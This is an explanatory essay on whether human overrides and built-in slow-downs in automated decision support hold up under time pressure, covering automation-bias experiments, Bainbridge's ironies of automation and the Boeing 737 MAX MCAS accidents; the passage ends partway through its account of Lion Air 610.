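# Do human overrides and built-in slow-downs in automated decision support hold under time pressure?

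## What overrides and slow-downs are, and how time limits could defeat them

A human override is a person's power to stop, reverse or reject what an automated system does or recommends. Engineers build overrides into airliners, nuclear control rooms, hospital software and weapons. They often add a slow-down, such as a delay or a compulsory second check, to keep people from taking a dangerous step in a rush. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, human overseers' powers include disregarding or reversing a high-risk system's output and halting the system with a "stop" button. People may not use these powers correctly when they have only minutes or seconds.

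When software at a passport desk reports that a traveller's face matches the photograph in their document, the officer may agree or disagree. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an experimental study of this kind of comparison, cites reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds for processing each passenger. That is much longer than the 5 or 6 seconds or so that people in no hurry need to compare two faces, but it must also cover everything else that happens at the desk. The officer can err by accepting a false match and letting an impostor through, or by rejecting a correct match and detaining an honest traveller. A hurried officer might make more of one mistake and fewer of the other.

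### The terms

The passport software is a decision-support system, meaning it recommends an action or judgement that a person may accept or reject. Rejecting the recommendation is an override, and so is stopping or reversing something a machine is already doing.

Systems differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An approval design acts only if a person agrees, while a veto design acts unless a person stops it in time. If the operator runs out of time, an approval design blocks every action, right or wrong, and a veto design lets every action through. Lack of time therefore pushes the two designs towards opposite errors, provided that people think before they approve.

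A slow-down is a delay, hold, extra check or automatic safe state that designers build in to prevent rushed decisions. Some slow-downs start only when a person acts, as when an operator halts a process to ask for a second opinion. The operator must first realise that something is wrong, which a hurried person may fail to do. Other slow-downs start automatically when a condition is met. These don't depend on anyone's alertness, but designers must choose the condition in advance, and the slow-downs waste time whenever it is met but nothing is wrong.

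The terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" come from hospital software. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a soft stop usually requires only that the user acknowledge a warning, while a hard stop prevents the user from continuing without a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, uses a looser definition, counting an alert as a hard stop if the prescriber has to respond to it. Even a compulsory yes/no box would qualify under that definition. The stricter definition is more useful when time is short, because a person in a hurry can tick a box without reading it. Here, a soft stop is therefore a warning the user can dismiss, and a hard stop is a block the user cannot pass without outside permission.

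Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and separates two errors. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

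Two rates measure how well human overrides work. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations or actions that the operator stops. The false-override rate is the share of correct recommendations or actions that the operator stops or rejects.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention still works. The operator has to fit four things into it:

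time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

Human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people fail at critical tasks, uses nearly the same division. The IDHEAS-ECA method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers failures in detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds a fifth type, failures in coordination between teams.

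Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm sounds 60 seconds before a pipe bursts. The crew needs 15 seconds to notice the alarm, 25 to diagnose the fault, 10 to decide and 5 to close a valve, which leaves 5 seconds to spare. If a confirmation screen holds the command for 10 seconds, the valve closes 5 seconds too late, even though the crew made no mistakes. A slow-down uses up some of the response time it is supposed to protect, so whether it helps depends on how much time there was.

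Averages are a poor guide to this comparison. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for response time can mask the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. If crews take 8 minutes on average and the plant allows 10, the average crew succeeds. But if crew times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about 16% of crews are late.

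The NRC's method deals with this by comparing whole probability distributions. It computes P<sub>t</sub>, the probability of failing because the time required exceeds the time available, and P<sub>c</sub>, the probability of failing at the thinking or the action even with adequate time. The overall probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

With the 16% from the example and an invented P<sub>c</sub> of 5%, P is about 20%. Better training that halves P<sub>c</sub> but doesn't make the crews faster lowers P only to about 18%, so improving how people think helps rather little when they really are short of time.

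Feeling rushed can also impair performance when there is enough time. The NRC lists "time pressure and stress" among the 20 influences on human performance from which analysts estimate P<sub>c</sub>, and it defines time pressure as a sense of urgency, which may not match the actual situation. A crew can therefore rush with ten minutes to spare or, presumably, feel calm with none.

Both times in the comparison are estimates rather than instrument readings, so a stated time budget is often a careful guess. Analysts estimate the time required from walkthroughs, recorded training exercises and interviews with experienced operators. People in a training exercise expect something to go wrong, so they probably notice it sooner. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes an exercise to gather advice on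 estimating the two times, which centered on a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with six specialists.

### Seconds per item

Time can also run short without any emergency, simply because there is too much to review. The arithmetic is easy:

review time per item = reviewers × working seconds ÷ items

Ten reviewers on an eight-hour shift have 288,000 seconds in total, enough to spend 288 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations or under 3 seconds on each of 100,000.

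The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Even if the director had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, or 1,152,000 seconds, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them.

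According to ProPublica, this was formally an approval design, with a doctor signing every denial, but it worked like a system with no human in it. The formula gives only an upper limit on attention, so it can show that careful review was impossible but not that it took place. A short review time is not always evidence of poor review, since some items need only a glance.

### Why more compliance is not always worse

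The catch rate alone is not enough to judge how well an operator reviews recommendations, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong and 900 are right. An operator reviews them under a generous deadline and then under a short one. The last column is for an operator who accepts every recommendation.

| | Generous deadline | Short deadline | Accepts everything |
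|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| False-override rate | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 90 | 36 | 0 |
| Total errors | 110 | 86 | 100 |

Under the short deadline, the operator misses 30 more wrong recommendations but rejects 54 fewer correct ones, so total errors fall. Even accepting every recommendation produces fewer errors than careful review, because correct recommendations are so common that rejecting 10% of them causes more errors than the reviewer prevents by catching wrong ones.

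The two errors rarely do equal harm. With these numbers, the generous deadline is better if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.8 times the harm of rejecting a right one. The ratio might be far higher for a missed missile or a lethal dose, although a false override can also kill. The ranking by total errors also depends on the machine's accuracy. If 20% of the recommendations were wrong and the operator's two rates stayed the same, the generous deadline would produce 120 errors and the short one 132, reversing the ranking.

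Greater compliance under pressure does not by itself show harm, because operators are meant to follow good advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a simulation with 120 medical students, who missed 38% to 47% fewer prescribing errors when alerts were correct and 25% to 33% more when the support was incorrect.

### Rival predictions about hurried people

One prediction is that time pressure makes people defer more to the machine, because they accept advice they cannot check. The catch rate and the false-override rate would then both fall, as in the table. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an index of reliance on AI advice did rise under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

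Another prediction is that time pressure worsens all performance equally, with or without a machine. People would then catch fewer wrong recommendations and reject more right ones. This is the bleaker possibility, because no drop in false overrides offsets the missed errors. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* fits this prediction fairly well, with accuracy of 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high, though misses appeared to rise more than false alarms.

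Many real systems are built in the hope that trained experts will resist time pressure, because practice has made the right response quick, and that both rates will stay about the same. Earlier research on face matching gives some reason to doubt this, since professional examiners as well as novices did worse when their viewing time was cut from 30 seconds to 2.

Each of these predictions could be true in some settings, and design details may decide which one holds. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reported mixed results overall, but found that people under pressure overrelied more when the AI's advice came before their own judgement. Telling the predictions apart requires both rates. How often people agreed with the machine doesn't show whether they trusted it sensibly or too much, and overall accuracy can hide a large change in the kind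 of error.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known case against relying on the expert at the controls comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that a designer who automates everything that can be automated leaves people with the tasks that were too hard to automate, and takes away the daily practice that would have prepared them for those tasks. Hollnagel and Dekker explain in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) that an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, is a solution that makes the problem bigger.

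Bainbridge argued that manual skill, especially fine timing, decays without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may take over as a novice. The operator may also know too little about the current situation. She noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time for this and acts on minimal information. Conditions at takeover are also likely to be abnormal, which calls for more skill than usual.

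Watching for trouble is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Alarms help, but automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, so the time budget is used up before the operator knows it has started. If a computer also decides faster than a person can, and on more information, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and the human monitor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Where a person must check the details, Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

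She also sorted failures by speed. A failure that takes only seconds and gives no warning needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. When failures are somewhat slower, operators can "buy time" with heavily practised manual responses, if they train often on a realistic simulator. Manual shutdown suits processes that can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. The crew of an aircraft in flight can't shut it down, so they must stabilise it.

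The paper is an argument with examples and contains no measured catch rates. Some of the studies Bainbridge cited favoured automation, including one in which an autopilot improved control in a complex setting, a cockpit simulator. She also did not assume that operators always defer to automation. She quoted Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and "much more often stepped in" when loads were heavy, which is the opposite of the prediction that people defer more under heavy loads. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She saw this as a matter of skill and status. Whether it was algorithm aversion depends on how good the automation was.

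### What would count as a brake that held

A brake can fail at five points, and an accident report that blames "human error" may be describing any of them.

For an override or slow-down to work, the control must exist, function, and be within reach of someone with authority to use it. The operator must notice that something needs to be stopped, and must use the control only when it is needed. Shutting down a healthy system is as much a failure as letting a faulty one run. The whole response must also finish while it can still have an effect.

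Lastly, the brake has to be effective, meaning that using it prevents the harm. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator may well notice the fault and take over correctly and early enough, but then make the process swing between extremes.

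## Laboratory tests of decision aids under time limits

In a laboratory, researchers can set the deadline and plant errors in the machine's advice, so they know which recommendations a participant should have rejected. In some experiments, hurried people did better with a machine's help than people who had time to think, while in others they accepted more of its mistakes. Both results can be true, because a shorter deadline can lead people to reject a smaller share of the machine's wrong recommendations and also a smaller share of its correct ones.

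### When hurrying helped

Rice and Keller (2009) reported the most optimistic result. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), participants with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and so performed worse than the aid would have alone. Participants under time pressure tended to comply, and they did as well as the aid or better.

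Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the aid's reliability as well as the deadline. Their participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task and depended on the aid more when hurried. Time pressure improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low. The researchers suggested that time pressure might stop people from ignoring good automation. Using it this way would be risky outside a laboratory, since someone has to know beforehand that the automation is good.

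The 2013 follow-up paper from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University narrowed the claim by varying how hard the targets were to find. Hurrying helped less when they were easy to find. This makes sense, because a person who can spot the target at a glance gains little by deferring to the aid.

Hurried people did not always defer more to an aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. For half of the images, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. The researchers found no sign that the shorter limit increased dependence on the aid. They noted that the earlier experiments had used much harsher time pressure, and that their own aid was hardly worth deferring to. Participants were right on 88.3% of images without it and 86.3% with it.

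The important comparison, then, is between the aid and the person under the same deadline. People had far more to gain from the aid in the face-matching experiment introduced earlier. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 online participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's verdict and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The first-answer figures below are calculated from the published averages.

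| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |

Hurrying lowered participants' performance by 4.8 points without the aid and by 2.2 points with it. Participants also switched their answers between "same" and "different" more often at 2 seconds (17.7% of pairs) than at 10 seconds (14.8%). The researchers' explanation is that hurried first answers were wrong more often, so participants disagreed more often with a system that was usually right, which gave them more occasions to switch. The increase therefore need not mean that they trusted the aid more.

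### What the measures can show

Several of these experiments score performance with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". The first quantity is called sensitivity. Its basic form is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who is guessing scores 0. The second quantity, the response criterion, describes how much evidence someone demands before saying "yes".

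The invented operator from the previous section shows why the distinction is useful. Under the generous deadline, the operator caught 80% of wrong recommendations and rejected 10% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2.12 for detecting wrong recommendations. Under the short deadline, the rates were 50% and 4%, which gives 1.75. The operator became worse at telling good advice from bad but made fewer errors in total, entirely because they were more reluctant to override a machine that was usually right.

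In the luggage experiment, participants' sensitivity (measured with a variant of d′) was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. The aid alone scored 2.59, so participants did better than the aid with 10 seconds but worse with 5. Hurried participants also demanded more evidence before calling something a threat, which helps explain why they missed more weapons. These scores measure how well people found weapons, but they are a poor measure of how well people supervised the aid, because someone who copied an excellent aid without looking would also score well.

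Weight of advice suits tasks where the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software suggests 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Moving about halfway towards advice is usually reasonable if it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, so a high weight isn't necessarily a fault.

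*Stuck on Suggestions* used a modified version of this measure. Its 28 participants, pathology staff who were nearly all qualified pathologists, estimated tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI predictions. They assessed half of the images under a 10-second countdown. The modified index, which rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, is the size of the change in the estimate divided by the sum of that size and the remaining distance to the advice. This keeps every score between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist who goes from 30% to 20% after advice of 50% scores 0.25 despite moving away from the advice.

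The two-week gap creates a related problem. People who estimate the same image twice will give somewhat different answers anyway, and the index counts some of that drift as reliance. Hurrying probably increases the drift. In the researchers' regression, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. This supports their reading, although noisier first estimates could also raise that weight. The rise in reliance is plausible but less certain than the index alone makes it look.

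How often people consult the automation is an even weaker measure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), participants planning missile strikes used the automation significantly more when time was short, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Error detection, also called the catch rate, is the closest measure of oversight, but a reliable aid makes few errors, so each participant gets few chances to catch one.

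### Less checking, and more missed errors

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had participants search for target letters in a simulated medical image. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with a mouse, which recorded how much they had looked at. Time pressure lowered their sensitivity when they worked without an aid, but not when they had a highly reliable one. They searched less under time pressure and less with the aid, and the researchers concluded that they were following the aid without checking it thoroughly. A manager who tracked only performance would not have noticed the reduced searching.

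If people check less, more of the machine's errors should get through. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. They also detected fewer of the automation's errors, according to a paper on military cadets and officers, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). A more transparent aid improved accuracy in general, but it did not cancel the effect of the shorter limit, perhaps because extra information takes time to read.

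Swaroop and colleagues found a similar effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Second-best answers earned half marks, so the AI scored 0.70 on average. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people copied.

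Their first experiment, with 159 participants, alternated five-minute blocks with and without visible timers. When the advice came with the question, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared. In a second experiment, they therefore assigned each of 316 participants to only one condition, and the increase was statistically significant. Experiments that switch the same people between timed and untimed work may understate the effect of a deadline. The time pressure in this study was mild, since the timer turned red at zero but people could keep working. Some of what the researchers counted as overreliance was also harmless by most standards, because a second-best medicine still worked.

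The evidence from the pathologists is less clear. The researchers looked for cases in which an expert's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong prediction. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers took this to mean that hurrying makes automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and such a wide spread of errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

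The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong predictions that misled an expert must be higher. On the threshold question, the AI's advice led experts to correct 29 mistakes and make 38 new ones. Yet it reduced the average error in their estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. A 2025 paper by the same team reports the same experiment, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

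In the face-matching experiment, people did much worse on the pairs that the system got wrong once they had seen its verdict. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 31% of its starting value with a 10-second limit, 45% with 5 seconds and 44% with 2 seconds. This would be expected if time pressure weakened oversight, but the difference between deadlines was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors per deadline for each person, so the experiment was unlikely to settle the question.

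### Why the team did worse than the aid alone

People using a good aid often made worse decisions than the aid would have made alone. The face-matching participants were right 77.6% to 79.8% of the time with a system that was right 92.3% of the time. In Rieger and Manzey's letter-search study, people using the aid had lower sensitivity than the aid alone at every level of time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays and again found that people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. They found no benefit from time pressure in either of the paper's two experiments.

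A little algebra explains much of this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, points out that in a yes-or-no task with fixed advice there are only two routes to a correct decision: agreeing with correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. If r is the aid's accuracy, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate, then

team accuracy = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

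The team beats the aid only if the errors it catches outnumber the good recommendations it throws away, which means

f < c(1 − r) ÷ r

The better the aid, the harder this becomes:

| Accuracy of the aid | Highest tolerable false-override rate if people catch half its errors | If they catch all its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| 85% | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| 92.3% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |

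The face-matching participants were much less accurate than the system alone. Each saw 78 pairs, of which the system judged 72 correctly, and on average they were correct on about 61.5. If they caught none of the system's six errors, they must have rejected over 10 of its correct verdicts. If they caught all six, they must have rejected over 16. Their false-override rate, the share of correct verdicts they rejected, was therefore between about 15% and 23%. Even if they had caught every error, they would have needed a rate of 8.3% or lower to match the system's accuracy.

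When someone disagrees with a machine that is usually right, either may be mistaken, and the person often has no good way to tell which, so these participants weren't being careless. The experiment made the judgment harder than it needs to be because the faces disappeared before the first answer and never came back. Participants had to settle each disagreement from memory, whereas an officer at a passport desk can look again.

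In the alien puzzles, people could check the AI's answer because all the rules needed to test it were on the screen. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, participants scored 0.58 on their own and 0.74 or 0.75 with the AI, depending on when they saw its advice. The AI alone scored 0.70. With timers running, the two aided groups still scored 0.72 and 0.75. The AI often erred, which left more room for people to improve on it. In the second experiment, the researchers divided participants who saw a mixture of assistance types by how much they overrelied on the AI. Only those who overrelied less beat both the AI and unaided people.

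The same formula reconciles the experiments on hurrying. If a shorter deadline makes people more compliant, they make fewer false overrides but also catch fewer of the aid's errors. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in the false override rate offsets a drop of 19 points in the catch rate. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, it offsets a drop of only 2.3 points. Rice and Keller's hurried participants could therefore have missed a much larger share of a reliable aid's errors and still scored better.

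If every error counts the same, the simplest way to improve most of these teams is to remove the person. But organisations usually keep a person to stop the rare failure that would do the most damage, and an average over ordinary trials barely measures whether the person would stop it.

### Seeing the advice first or last

How much time pressure harms performance depends partly on when the advice appears. In the luggage experiments with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, time pressure harmed the performance of people who had no aid and of people who saw the aid's recommendation before inspecting the image, but not of people who saw it afterwards. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment.

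Swaroop and colleagues compared the same two arrangements. With timers running in their first experiment, people copied 42% of the AI's wrong or second-best answers if they had answered for themselves first, and 56% if they had not. However, answering first took an average of 56 seconds per puzzle instead of 39. In the second experiment, accuracy under time pressure did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. One likely reason is that people who commit to an answer first also reject more good advice. The extra 17 seconds may be worth it for an operator with a minute to spare, but an operator with only 40 seconds in total would run out of time at that pace.

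### Can students and online workers stand in for operators?

Most participants in this research were not operators. The luggage screeners in the 5-and-10-second experiment were novices who took part for course credit or nine euros. Participants in the face-matching and alien-doctor experiments came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, another follow-up to Rice and Keller's work, tested 72 university students with an aid that was right 95% of the time.

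Expertise seems to reduce deference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific workers on tutoring decisions, without varying the deadline. When participants saw only the AI's label, the Prolific workers were wrong on 75.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, and the tutors on 66.0%. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-step scale of experience was associated with a reliance index 0.06 lower, about the size of the countdown's effect. On this estimate, a pathologist with over 15 years of practice would score 0.18 lower than one with under five, although only two of the 28 were in that lowest group. Tests on novices therefore probably overstate how much trained people defer, but the pathologists' results suggest that time pressure can make experts defer more too.

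*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants facing higher stakes took longer over their decisions but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that people with nothing at stake defer out of laziness and would be more careful if the outcome mattered. Caring about the outcome may make people less willing to trust their own judgement over a machine's.

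Another limitation is that, although the pathologists used a real image-recognition model, many of the other aids were simulations with a fixed error rate. *Offloading Score* (2026) is closer to current practice. Its participants built web applications with any AI tools they liked, with 20 people given one hour and 20 given four. The researchers wanted to validate a new measure of reliance, and they reasoned that a valid measure should give higher scores under the shorter limit. Because they assumed that time pressure increases reliance, the study is a weak test of that effect.

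Laboratory tests have the most trouble reproducing how rarely real systems fail. In the luggage experiment, half of the images contained a gun or a knife, the aid was wrong on 9 of every 60 images, and the researchers had warned participants that it could miss a threat or raise a false alarm. The session lasted about an hour. A working screener may go months without seeing a gun, and so has much longer to learn that the machine is usually right.

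## The Boeing 737 MAX stabilizer cutout

Airline pilots, too, can work for years without meeting a particular fault. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on three flights of the Boeing 737 MAX, then a new airliner, kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading. All three crews had a pair of switches that could shut the software off. One crew used them and landed. The other two flights, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

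The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software with a veto design, so it could move the aircraft's controls without the pilots' prior approval.

### How MCAS moved the stabilizer

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with a hinged surface called the elevator along its back edge. The control column moves the elevator. An electric motor moves the whole stabilizer, so pilots can "trim" the aircraft instead of continually pulling or pushing on the column. If the stabilizer is far enough out of trim, the elevator cannot counteract it.

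Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a higher and more forward position. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, and MCAS compensated by trimming the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, set out the original logic in its review of the aircraft. According to the FAA (2020), MCAS worked as follows:

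1. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, a sensor reports an angle of attack above a threshold.
2. MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. If a pilot presses the electric trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stops and the stabilizer moves the way the pilot wants.
4. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS resets.
5. Five seconds later, if the sensor still reports a high angle, MCAS trims the nose down again.

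A full movement of 2.5 degrees takes about 9.3 seconds, close to the 9 or 10 seconds that the flight recorders registered.

In normal use, the angle of attack soon fell and MCAS reversed its trim. But a broken sensor could report a high angle for the whole flight. Pressing the trim switch, the pilots' most natural override, then stopped MCAS for a few seconds but also rearmed it, so even a short press led to another nose-down command. Each command also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. Suppose, with invented figures, that MCAS trimmed 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot trimmed 2 degrees back. After five rounds, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees out of trim, although the pilot had responded every time.

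The two cutout switches, on the stand between the pilots, could keep MCAS from moving the stabilizer again. They disconnected the trim motor from MCAS and the autopilot, but also from the pilots' own electric trim switches. The stabilizer then stayed where it was unless the crew moved it by hand.

### The assumption of an immediate response

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must classify how dangerous each possible failure would be. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing did this for MCAS. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing based on FAA guidance: pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls; doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the column, for example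 by retrimming; and they would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

Boeing also concluded that crews would recognise continuous nose-down trimming as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, then paused for five seconds before trimming again, which probably made it look less like a runaway.

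The FAA's flight-test guide also assumed "immediate action" from the pilot and concluded that heavy control forces would not last "for any significant duration". Neither phrase specifies a time in seconds.

Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" hazard did not require backups such as a second sensor, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so Boeing was in effect relying on a fast pilot response instead of a second sensor. The sensors sit on the outside of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport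 equipment can hit them. The committee cited a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS command and watching how pilots responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they felt the column grow heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause such a movement in flight. A false reading would also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The test pilots therefore responded to the stabilizer movement without these other warnings. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the movement,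 whatever the cause.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, a Boeing test pilot noticed MCAS working against his trim inputs during a slow-speed manoeuvre. When another engineer asked what would happen with faulty sensor data, a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not do so on either accident flight. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation and decided against a redesign, because crews would manage with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

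The committee also reported that one of Boeing's test pilots took about 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, which made the scenario "catastrophic". One full MCAS movement lasts roughly that long. The result shows that the "major" rating was safe only if pilots reacted within seconds, and that a professional test pilot might not. A single result can't show how often airline crews would be that slow.

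### Three crews with the same fault

The timings below come from the NTSB's summary of the preliminary accident reports, except for the times from takeoff to crash, which come from the House committee.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
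| Use of the electric trim switches | Countered several movements | Countered more than 20, the last few only partly | Countered the first partly and the second fully |
| Use of the cutout switches | Yes, for the rest of the flight after a brief reconnection | No | Yes, but apparently reconnected before impact |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed 13 minutes after takeoff | Crashed 6 minutes after takeoff |

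The first two flights used the same aircraft. On the earlier one, the stick shaker was active from takeoff to landing. The crew countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the stabilizer switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once, which confirmed the diagnosis. He cut the motor out again, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed.

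The next crew, on Lion Air 610, took off on October 29, 2018. They asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and later their speed, presumably because they couldn't trust their instruments. They countered the first two nose-down movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it works only with the flaps retracted. The House committee found that pilots were uninformed about MCAS, and the crew probably did not realise that extending the flaps had stopped it. They retracted the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes.

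That is at least one movement every 18 seconds on average. The crew countered every one, though the last few only partly, while flying the aircraft with the stick shaker active and their instruments showing different readings. Judged only by how often they responded, they did very well, but they never used the control that would have ended the cycle. Constant trimming left them little time to look for it.

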